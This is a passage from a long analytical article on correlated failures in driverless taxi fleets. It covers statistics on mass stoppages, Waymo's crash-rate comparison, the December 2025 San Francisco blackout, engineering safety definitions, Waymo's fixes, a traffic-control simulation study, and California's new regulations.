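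In the 800-car fleet from the earlier examples, *p* is 0.02, so 16 cars are stuck on average. If the cars fail independently, *r* is 0, the variance is 15.68 and the standard deviation is about 4. If *r* is 0.1, the bracket on the right becomes 80.9. The variance rises to about 1,268 and the standard deviation to about 36, although the average is still 16.

| Correlation between two cars | Standard deviation, 800 cars (average 16 stuck) | Standard deviation, 8,000 cars (average 160 stuck) |
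|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 113 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 354 |

A correlation of 0.01 between cars' failures would be hard to notice by comparing two cars, but a fleet of 800 contains 319,600 pairs. Compared with uncorrelated failures, this correlation triples the standard deviation of the number of failed cars in that fleet and makes it about nine times as large in a fleet of 8,000. If failures are uncorrelated, an operator needs fewer spare helpers and tow trucks per car as its fleet grows, but with a correlation of 0.1, a fleet ten times the size needs about ten times as many.

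Dividing the cars among several companies helps if their failures are unrelated. Four fleets of 200 cars, each with an internal correlation of 0.1, would together have a standard deviation of about 18 failures, instead of 36 for a single fleet of 800. Different software and servers make some failures unrelated, but all four fleets would still meet the same dark traffic signals in a blackout.

### Why the standard deviation can mislead

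The correlation between cars' failures over a whole year can be small even if much of the fleet gets stuck at once one evening. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 2% chance of being stuck at any moment, except during one five-hour blackout, when the chance is 50%. During the blackout, about 400 cars are stuck at any moment, but this raises the average for the year only from 16 to 16.2. The correlation between any two cars is about 0.007, and the standard deviation of the number of stuck cars is 10.

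An engineer who assumed a bell curve with that average and standard deviation would put 400 stuck cars about 38 standard deviations above the average, and so would rule out an event that happens every year. By contrast, a yearly correlation of 0.1 with the same average of 16 would require half the fleet to be stuck for about 74 hours a year, far more than any company has reported.

The formula is therefore useful for showing that problems don't average out across a large fleet, but it can't replace a separate estimate of what happens in the worst few hours. To make that estimate, an operator has to work out what could stop many cars at once, how likely that is and how many cars it would affect.

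### Shared causes in the beta-factor model

Reliability engineers faced this problem long before driverless taxis existed. A nuclear plant may have two cooling pumps so that cooling continues if one fails, but a flood or a bad batch of parts can disable both. In the mid-1970s the engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failures into independent ones and ones with a shared cause. Beta (β) is the fraction with a shared cause.

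If each pump has a probability *Q* of failing, the chance that both fail is approximately

((1 − β)*Q*)² + β*Q*

Suppose *Q* is one in 1,000. If β is 0, the probability that both pumps fail is one in a million. If β is 0.1, it is about one in 10,000, or 100 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third pump of the same kind would barely help. Engineers gain more by reducing β, for example by buying pumps of different designs or putting them in separate rooms.

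Suppose *Q* is 0.02 and β is 0.1 for the 800 cars. The shared cause then stops the whole fleet 0.2% of the time, or about 17.5 hours a year. For the rest of the year, about 14 cars are stuck on average. If the cars failed independently, the probability of all 800 being stuck at once would have more than 1,300 zeros after the decimal point.

When *Q* is small, β is also close to the correlation *r* between any two cars, which is about 0.098 in this example. β is easier to connect to causes. An operator could estimate it from its stoppage records as the share of stuck time that came from shared causes. In the example of the five-hour blackout, that share is only about 1.4%, because sixteen cars stuck throughout the year add up to far more hours than 400 cars stuck for five hours.

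The model's main weakness is that it assumes a shared cause stops either every unit or none. This fits a server failure fairly well if every car stops when it loses the link, but it fits a blackout badly because many cars get through and some are outside the affected area. More flexible versions give each unit some probability of being disabled by a shared shock, or give separate probabilities for two, three or more units failing together. These versions are more realistic, but they need data on how many cars each past event stopped, and companies have published very little of it.

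### Waymo's crash comparison

The strongest case for driverless fleets is that they seem to prevent most of the scattered harm that human drivers cause. The latest figures on Waymo's *Safety Impact* page cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
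|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Because some streets are more dangerous than others, Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are missing from police records.

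Without that last adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so any that are missing from police records make its advantage look smaller than it is.

The result for serious injuries is less precise because it is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies about three actual crashes compared with 58 expected for human drivers. For a count of three, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. If the human benchmark is exact, the reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

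Deaths are too rare for this kind of comparison. Americans have roughly 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only three or four over the distance Waymo has driven. The rate on Waymo's streets may differ, because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads.

Insurance claims offer a partial check on the police data. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study covering 25.3 million miles found that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to newer cars with driver-assistance technology, so the age of human-driven cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

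*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers, so it doesn't need a benchmark for miles driven. Intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars, which agrees in direction with Waymo's results. This comparison can't show that driverless cars crash less often overall.

In Waymo's data, the largest reduction in the number of injury crashes is also at intersections, with 15 crashes between vehicles instead of an expected 404. The smallest statistically significant percentage reduction is 48%, for front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 instead of an expected 169). The table doesn't show who was at fault or which vehicle hit the other, but some human drivers probably ran into the back of a Waymo that stopped unexpectedly.

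Waymo announced in September that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the estimated reduction in injury crashes, counting one injured person per crash, so "at least" overstates its certainty. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that have already been mapped, so the data cover a limited setting. But an 82% reduction over 271 million miles is too large for the method's known weaknesses to fully explain.

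### Mass failures and crashes per mile

These crash figures don't count a car that stands at a dark signal for twenty minutes without hitting anything. They exclude any of the 1,593 stoppage events in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, that didn't involve a collision. They also exclude a delay to an ambulance, even if it harms the patient.

The comparison also leaves out some crashes that a stopped car helps to cause. Waymo includes only crashes in which something made contact with its vehicle. If a driver swerves around a stationary Waymo and hits a cyclist, the crash doesn't count. This rule is reasonable because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact. The comparison is fair for ordinary driving, where few cars stop in a lane for long, but it is much less useful in a blackout, when dozens may do so.

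Averaging hides mass failures even when they cause crashes. If a blackout caused ten more injury crashes in Waymo's fleet in a single night, the fleet's total would rise from about 183 to 193, and its rate from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles. The reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%, so someone reading the annual figures might not notice a night that people in the city would consider a disaster.

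Mileage is also a poor measure of exposure to this risk. A stuck car drives no miles, so the hours in which a fleet performs worst add almost nothing to its total mileage. More useful measures would be the largest number of cars stuck at once, how long they were stuck and how many blocked a lane, published alongside crash rates.

### *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*

Before the San Francisco outage, Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen described this gap in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They listed mass strandings among the safety problems that driverless cars had already caused, and asked what would happen if an earthquake or another "common cause infrastructure failure" disrupted communications or cut power to traffic signals.

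Their example was the 2023 North Beach jam, which they attributed to an overloaded mobile network. Cruise had by then withdrawn that explanation, which weakens the example. But their question doesn't depend on it, because cars that need a network and outside help can lose both in a disaster.

Koopman and Widen trace the gap to the definitions in engineering standards. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It defines harm as injury to people and covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. A taxi that stops as its designers intended hasn't malfunctioned, and the people stuck behind it haven't been injured, so engineers can follow these definitions and still miss the problem. UL 4600, a newer standard for driverless vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment, but Koopman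 and Widen consider this still too narrow.

Their proposed definitions include changes to these terms:

- *Loss* would include harm to society, such as a blocked emergency route, regardless of who was to blame.
- *Risk* would cover patterns of losses as well as single ones, and would depend on how much they matter to the people affected. Correlated losses would count explicitly.
- *Safety* would mean meeting a set of constraints. A low average risk could be one of them, but it couldn't make up for breaking another.

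One of their hypothetical cases shows why they reject a single average. Suppose driverless cars halved total road deaths but doubled the number of pedestrians killed. Pedestrians would have good reason to object, even though the average had improved. Similarly, a fleet could reduce injuries over the year and still fail a requirement to keep fire routes clear in a blackout. They suggest that cars could be required to avoid a road where another robotaxi from the fleet is already stuck.

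Koopman and Widen acknowledge that a constraint can reduce a system's total benefit, and perhaps even its overall safety. If a city kept driverless taxis off the road until they met a very strict blackout rule, some passengers would ride with tired or drunk drivers in the meantime. Koopman and Widen also leave it to "stakeholders" to judge how much a loss matters. Waymo and San Francisco's fire department would probably judge this very differently, and the approach includes no method for settling such disagreements.

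Waymo could also object that human drivers block fire engines. Koopman and Widen accept that people make every kind of mistake on their list, and they note that none of the San Francisco fire department's 74 reports of interference had definitively led to harm. Their argument for broader definitions holds even if driverless cars are no worse than people on average, because it requires only that some serious harms don't show up in the average. The December outage supports that premise.

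### Scattered harm against concentrated harm

Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week in early 2026. At that pace and the difference in rates above, they would have about 42 fewer crashes with serious injury or death in a year than human drivers would over the same distance. There is no public evidence that the stopped cars in December seriously injured anyone, although the outcome for the patient whose ambulance had to wait is unknown. On the record so far, the fleet prevents much more harm from scattered crashes than it has caused when many cars failed at once.

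This estimate assumes that each driverless mile replaces one that a person would have driven. Some riders would otherwise have taken a bus or train, which is much safer than a car. Koopman and Widen also raise this problem. The estimate is also little guide to a disaster worse than any the fleets have faced. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," Koopman told Reuters, as Insurance Journal reported.

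The same number of stopped cars does more harm when they all stop at once. If 400 cars each block a lane for ten minutes on different days, other drivers go around them and an ambulance can take another street. If all 400 stop in the same ten minutes, that other street may be blocked too. A large blackout or earthquake also leads to more emergency calls, so the cars block streets when more emergency vehicles need to use them.

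Suppose that once in ten years, a disaster turned a fleet's stopped cars into a serious obstacle for rescuers. At the rate above, the stopped cars would have to cause about 420 serious injuries or deaths to cancel ten years of benefit. That seems unlikely for a fleet of today's size. But the benefit grows roughly in line with the miles driven, while the harm from a mass stoppage can grow faster, because each extra stopped car makes it more likely that a street is completely blocked. This is a reason to favor a proposal that Koopman and Missy Cummings both support, according to Insurance Journal, which is to make operators meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

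A city doesn't have to accept mass failures to get the average safety benefit, which is the strongest objection to excusing them. Crashes fall mainly because the cars watch the road constantly and never drink or fall asleep. The cars would probably lose very little of that advantage if they crossed dark traffic signals without waiting for a confirmation they didn't need. Waymo's good record is a reason to keep its cars on the road, but not to leave a known cause of mass stoppages unfixed.

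### One repair for the whole fleet

Shared software also makes a fleet easier to correct than human drivers. Three days after the outage, Waymo said it was updating its whole fleet with information about power failures so that the cars could cross dark traffic signals more decisively, Insurance Journal reported. A car that had never encountered a dark signal could then benefit from the thousands of crossings other cars had made.

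Human drivers learn from each other much more slowly than cars in a fleet do. A driver in Malone who narrowly avoids a crash at a dark signal may be more careful next time, but the driver behind learns little from it. Governments therefore often have to change the road. Since 2018, Hillsborough County has been adding solar-powered red beacons to its signals, which flash when a signal has lost power and its backup battery is empty. By May 2025, the county had fitted 173 intersections and planned to cover all 353 it owns. The beacons help every driver who passes, and perhaps driverless cars too, but crews have to install them one intersection at a time.

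A software update can quickly fix a problem across a fleet, but only if engineers have recognized the problem. A mistake in the update can also spread to as many cars as the fix. Engineers can use the failures of one bad night to prevent repeats across the fleet, while human drivers will go on making the same scattered mistakes. But no large driverless fleet has yet been through a major urban earthquake, so the first one that does will be relying on software that has never been used in one.

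## Software fixes, tests and rules for the next outage

Waymo changed its software and emergency response within weeks of the San Francisco outage, and California tightened its rules for driverless cars in 2026. Most of these measures address a real weakness, but there is little public evidence that they work. No large power cut seems to have tested them as of early December 2026.

### Alerts for a surge in requests

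Waymo told the CPUC in January that it had set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. These alerts let staff call in more helpers, stop accepting riders or withdraw cars while the queue for remote assistance is still short.

Waymo hasn't published its threshold, but a rough calculation suggests that such an alert can be quick and reliable. Suppose requests about dark signals normally arrive independently, at an average of two every ten minutes, and the alert goes off when ten arrive within ten minutes. False alarms would then occur by chance in about 0.005% of ten-minute periods, or two or three times a year. On December 20, Waymo's cars crossed about ten dark signals a minute, if most of the 7,000 crossings happened between noon and 11 PM. If one crossing in ten led to a request, the alert would go off in about ten minutes.

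An alert based on the number of help requests can still come late. On December 20, requests began to surge about five hours after the first signals went dark. Counting the dark signals that cars detect, whether or not the cars request help, would have given hours more warning. This matters more now because Waymo's other main change is meant to reduce requests, so a blackout could spread across a district while few requests reach the staff.

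### A marker for blacked-out regions

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars treat a dark traffic signal there as one that has probably lost power. The cars use this information at the stop line, before they request confirmation, which keeps a queue of requests from forming. Three days after the outage, Waymo also said it was adapting its confirmation procedure to the current size of its fleet. It hasn't explained whether cars in a marked region skip confirmation or just request it less often.

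A car needs a connection to receive the marker, but perhaps only once. If it stores the marker at 2 PM, it can still use it at 6 PM, after nearby mobile masts have run out of battery power. Waymo should therefore send the marker early and to every car in the city, including those that haven't yet entered the district. The marker also needs an expiry time. If it expires after an hour, a car without a connection loses it when the network is at its worst, but if it lasts all night, the car may go on assuming a blackout after the power has returned.

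The marker also depends on a correct outage report. A utility's outage map shows which customers have no power, but a traffic signal may have a backup battery or draw on a different circuit from the buildings around it. Waymo's cars could provide better information because they detect the signals directly, but their reports could be slow to arrive. If 300 signals are dark and the fleet crosses ten of them a minute, each junction is crossed once every half hour on average, so it could take that long for a car to report that a signal is working again. Combining reports from neighboring junctions would shorten the delay, though power can return to one block before the next.

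An outdated marker makes a car more likely to mistake a hidden red light for a dark signal. Waymo hasn't said how it creates, updates or removes the marker, so outsiders can't judge how large this risk is.

### Incident managers, triage and tow crews

Waymo told the CPUC that a team of incident managers with more than 100 years of combined public safety experience works around the clock, supported by more than 100 specialists when needed. According to SFCTA, Waymo told San Francisco supervisors in March that it had given hotline staff more training and created a form of triage for urgent problems.

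These figures describe the staff's experience, but the December failure resulted from insufficient capacity. A hundred years of combined experience could mean ten people with ten years each. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when the company would increase capacity.

Waymo has published least about its retrieval crews. At the hearing, the company and the city agreed that emergency crews too often had to remove disabled cars. For emergency crews to stop doing this, Waymo needs enough people of its own. Its roadside staff and tow trucks removed 62 cars in the December outage. If each removal took a crew 40 minutes in jammed streets, ten crews would need about four hours to remove that many.

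### Crowds and floods in 2026

The jam after the July 4 fireworks partly tested these changes. It happened in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026).

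The jam tested Waymo's incident response, which performed poorly even though the date and place of the fireworks were known in advance. It didn't test the blackout marker, because crowds and traffic caused the trouble. A Waymo spokesperson replied that the company had successfully supported the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches, which is some evidence that its cars can handle crowds. But the fireworks drew people to an area with few exits, which is more like an evacuation.

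Waymo paused service in San Francisco on November 18 after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it stopped all service in the city at 4 AM, before the next storms arrived, and gave no end date (Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*).

The second pause is encouraging because it shows that Waymo is willing to suspend service before its cars get stuck. But Waymo had warning that time, and a substation fire gives none, so the pause doesn't show that Waymo can clear the streets quickly.

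### Rehearsing a blackout

Waymo generates artificial driving scenes to train and test its software on rare situations. This helps with a single car's decisions, but many of the problems in December came from the way cars, helpers and traffic affected each other. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first driverless car in a line doesn't know what to do, the rest "turn into paperweights". A simulation of one car at one junction can't reproduce this effect on the cars behind.

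No operator appears to have published the results of a fleet-wide blackout drill. Several useful tests would be fairly cheap, though:

- **Replaying the outage.** Waymo could run its new software on recordings of the 7,000 crossings, with the marker switched on, and count how often the cars would still ask for help. The recorded traffic wouldn't react to the cars' new choices, but the count would directly test the claim that the marker reduces requests.
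- **Overloading the help desk.** On a quiet night, the company could add simulated requests to the queue until the volume was five times normal and measure how long answers took. Real requests would have to take priority.
- **Cutting the link.** Engineers could disconnect a few cars on a closed course, with employees inside, and check whether they finish their trips, park or stop in the lane. They could then shut down the main servers and check that the tools for recovering cars still worked.

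If the software made no requests in a replay of just 300 crossings, the true request rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence, because a 1% rate would produce at least one request in about 95% of such samples. This assumes that the crossings are independent. Crossings on the same rainy evening aren't, so a good sample would include several outages.

Separate tests would still miss combinations of problems, such as an overloaded network that delays answers while cars block the retrieval crews. A joint drill with the city could cover more of these. In the drill, dispatchers would call the hotline, police would close an area, and the company would have to move its cars out while some had no connection.

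No published summary of California's test requirements mentions a blackout drill. The state's 2026 regulations require companies to complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for ordinary cars. If a car passes three signals per mile and one signal in 10,000 is dark, it would pass about 15 dark signals in 50,000 miles, probably one at a time. The regulations also require a safety case, a documented argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Regulators could ask companies to include the results of blackout drills in it.

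### A simulation with robot vehicles in place of traffic lights

Driverless cars could in principle improve traffic in a blackout. In *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024; preprint 2023) simulated junctions where driverless cars control traffic in place of lights. They reconstructed traffic at six junctions in Colorado Springs from the city's counts of turning vehicles, and trained their software on four of the junctions.

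Once a robot vehicle comes within 30 meters of the junction, its software chooses "stop" or "go" every second. The choice depends on the vehicle's distance from the junction, the queue length and average wait in each of eight traffic streams, and which parts of the junction are occupied. The robot vehicles share their waiting times and queue lengths by radio.

Wang and colleagues trained the software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The reward is *w* for going and −*w* for stopping, where *w* is the average wait in the vehicle's own stream divided by 200. A choice that conflicts with other vehicles in the junction reduces the reward by 1. Longer waits therefore favour going, but the penalty discourages going when it would cause a conflict.

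A hand-written rule checks each robot vehicle's choice to stop or go, and holds the vehicle back if there is conflicting traffic in the junction. If several robot vehicles in conflicting streams choose to go, the one with the highest score for waiting time and queue length goes first. Without this rule, the software failed to learn. A robot vehicle that stops also holds back the human drivers behind it, so a few robot vehicles can control a whole junction.

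In the blackout test, every signal suddenly went dark. With only simulated human drivers, one junction reached gridlock within 15 minutes. When half the vehicles were robots, waiting times stayed low and stable at all four junctions. The study's main experiments, also without traffic lights, compared average waits with those under the city's working signals:

| Junction | 50% robot vehicles | 70% robot vehicles | 100% robot vehicles |
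|---|---|---|---|
| I | 15% longer | 26% shorter | 42% shorter |
| II | 42% shorter | 49% shorter | 53% shorter |
| III | 41% longer | 3% shorter | 22% shorter |
| IV | 16% longer | 10% shorter | 67% shorter |

When robot vehicles made up half the traffic, they prevented gridlock, but waits at three of the four junctions were longer than with working lights. Wang and colleagues also report that 5% was enough to prevent congestion at one junction with 700 vehicles an hour. They count a junction as congested only when the average speed falls below 1 meter per second, so traffic can be slow without counting as congested.

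The simulated human drivers do not represent real ones well. Without robots or lights, they caused congestion at 200 vehicles an hour. In the Memphis blackout of July 2023, real drivers got 2,453 vehicles through one large intersection in an hour, about 12 times as many. The intersections differ, but probably not by enough to explain the difference in traffic. People at a dark signal take turns, edge forward and wave each other through, while the study's driver model mainly adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Much of the robots' apparent benefit may come from comparing them with drivers who are unrealistically bad at sharing an intersection.

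The study also leaves out the failure that mattered most in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars stood still while they waited for an answer. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when robot vehicles suddenly go offline, for example because their software fails, but in their tests these vehicles keep driving like human drivers. The method still worked fairly well even when 20% of transmissions between vehicles failed, and it could use short-range radio that doesn't need a mobile mast. But carmakers would have to agree on what their cars send each other.

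The small number of robot vehicles is another obstacle. Driverless taxis make up perhaps 3% of moving traffic in San Francisco, below the study's 5%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when robot vehicles are scarce, human drivers can change lanes to get around them, which can cause congestion and deadlock. The more useful part of the design for current fleets is that each car decides for itself every second whether to go, without waiting for a person to confirm.

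### The 30-second hotline and emergency zones

California's main legal response to stopped driverless cars, AB 1777, predates the outage. The legislature passed it in 2024 after complaints from San Francisco's emergency services, and its hotline requirement took effect on July 1, 2026. Under the law's text on FindLaw, a company must continuously monitor the status of each car on a public road and staff a free emergency line, which a remote operator who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) adds that responders near a car must be able to reach such an operator through a voice link within 30 seconds.

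The hotline requirement should be cheap to meet. The 31 calls that dispatchers made on December 20 took a total of 156 minutes over about five hours, equivalent to keeping one line busy about half the time. If calls of that length came at random, three people with no other duties could answer about 98% of them immediately. Calls probably cluster during an emergency, but even five or six people would be few for a company with thousands of cars.

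The 30-second limit applies only to answering the phone, not to moving the car. In December, 27 minutes after first calling about the Waymo blocking an ambulance, fire department staff were still asking when a field team would arrive. The law also lets emergency officials move a car themselves or direct how it should move. That may be the fastest solution when someone's life is at risk, but it gives the job back to emergency crews, whom both Waymo and the city want to spare this work.

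AB 1777 also allows emergency geofencing, in which emergency officials close an area to driverless cars by sending companies an electronic message. According to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. The DMV's adopted rules require the company to "issue direction" to its cars to leave or avoid the area, so the two-minute limit applies to sending the order, not to clearing the area. The DMV issues the state's permits for driverless cars and can restrict or suspend them if cars violate the closure.

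Emergency zones suit a fire on one street because they keep more cars from arriving. In December, the city asked companies to keep their cars away from the fire in Chinatown, and a similar message is now legally binding.

A zone covering a whole blackout would work much less well. Suppose a car has to cross ten dark signals to get out, asks for help at each one, and waits ten minutes for each answer. It would spend 100 minutes waiting, and hundreds of other cars might be trying to leave too. Cars deep inside the area would often do better to park at the nearest safe place. The order also reaches cars over the mobile network, so a car without a connection may never receive it.

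### What the DMV counts

The DMV adopted its new regulations on April 28, 2026, with some taking effect immediately and others over the following months. Companies now have to report "vehicle immobilizations", including how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars were immobilized at once. The old reports on testing didn't measure such mass failures.

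However, the definition of an immobilization excludes most of the December stoppages. According to the California State Assembly, the car must be stopped in an active lane, be unable to continue, and need someone to retrieve it or to drive it in person or remotely. At most about 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events would have counted, because the rest ended when the car drove on by itself. A car that blocked a lane for 50 minutes, then received an answer and drove on, would not appear in these reports.

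A better definition would count any stop in a live lane that lasted more than a few minutes, however it ended. A federal bill, the AV Safety Data Act (H.R. 4376), would require companies to publish their driverless mileage and report unplanned stops and blocked emergency vehicles, according to SFCTA (2026). A House subcommittee considered it at a hearing on January 13, 2026. The bill might help, depending on whether "unplanned stops" includes those after which the car drove on.

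Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives the starting date as July 1, 2026, while the Assembly's paper gives January 1. July is more plausible because the DMV didn't adopt the regulations until April. The company has 72 hours to respond, but according to the Assembly's paper, the notice carries no specified penalty. In a blackout, officers directing traffic are unlikely to have time to write one for every stopped car.

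The California DMV applies the regulations' standards for remote staff to both test fleets and fleets in regular service. Remote assistants need training and a valid driver's license, which can be foreign, and must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop. The standards don't specify how many assistants a company needs. In December, Waymo's cars had already stopped, and the company needed more people to get them moving.

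### Restricting a fleet after a failure

When the San Francisco outage happened, the DMV could suspend or revoke a company's permit but had no formal power to impose anything milder. After Cruise's cars blocked streets in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. It can now limit a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a person in the car under certain conditions.

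The department used its new powers on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three Waymos had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get around a police traffic break, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo emphasized that the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo also restricted its freeway driving in other states, and Hogan reports that it suspended interstate operation nationwide.

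That order was unrelated to power cuts, but it shows that the DMV can act within days and restrict a fleet only in the situation it handles badly. After another mass stoppage, the department could cap the number of cars the company runs in a city until it passes a blackout test. A cap would limit the damage from the next failure but not prevent it.

China suspended new licenses for level 4 cars after the Wuhan stoppage and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension stopped fleets from expanding and companies from starting new test projects. It also affected Pony AI and WeRide, though the cars that stopped in Wuhan belonged to Baidu.

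Such a pause in expansion is defensible while the cause is unknown, since other companies might have the same weakness. But it doesn't repair the cars already on the road. It also gives companies with good backup systems no advantage over those without them, unless regulators let each company resume expansion as soon as it passes specific tests.

### Whether the outage calls for new rules

The CPUC opened a proceeding on driverless passenger service, R.25-08-013, in August 2025. After the outage, it asked companies which safety and reliability problems it should consider there. Waymo replied that the outage raised none that the proceeding should address, because its cars had recognized most dark signals and it had already identified improvements.

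Waymo's objection to rules that prescribe how a car should drive is fair. If the commission had required human confirmation at every dark signal, the rule would have made the December queue worse and prevented Waymo from fixing the problem quickly. The DMV was also working on new emergency response regulations at the time.

The argument is much weaker on disclosure. Waymo released its count of stoppage events voluntarily, and said in its filing that doing so doesn't waive its claim to keep such data confidential in future. After the next outage, the public might not even learn how many stops there were. The CPUC could require companies to publish the number, length and location of stops after any mass failure without telling them how to build their software.

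San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie asked for stronger rules a few weeks after the July 4 jam. "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote to California's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin. He wanted companies to prove they were ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns before deploying their cars. KQED notes that the mayor has little authority to set standards, even within the city.

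Philip Koopman similarly told Reuters that, after a badly handled blackout, regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't require some proof of readiness for an earthquake, as Insurance Journal reported. Missy Cummings's call for federal rules on remote operations makes sense because one pool of helpers can serve cars in several states. California can check how quickly a company answers calls from San Francisco, but a surge in Phoenix might occupy the same helpers. To address what went wrong in December, a rule would have to require testing the pool under a heavy load, since a fixed ratio of helpers to cars could be higher than needed on ordinary days and still too low in a blackout.

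As Smith describes it, the emergency planning that Bryant Walker Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley propose would prepare for lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, roads blocked by driverless cars, and large numbers of people who depend on those cars to get around. That dependence complicates the simplest remedy, suspending service early. If many residents no longer own a car, a fleet that shuts down in an emergency may leave them without a way out.

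Smith says developers need to plan with local officials, who often know the most but have the least power. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee recommended scenario planning and "break-the-glass plans for emergencies," but the US Department of Transportation later disbanded the committee. Smith also wants Waymo to explain what went wrong in each incident and what it still doesn't know, and to say when it has made the changes it promised.

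The San Francisco County Transportation Authority is working with its counterpart in Contra Costa County to use a federal road safety grant for emergency plans and communication procedures. At the March hearing, supervisors asked Waymo and the city's agencies to take part. The grant could pay for a joint drill, which no company can run alone, but the city has little power to make Waymo join one or publish the results.
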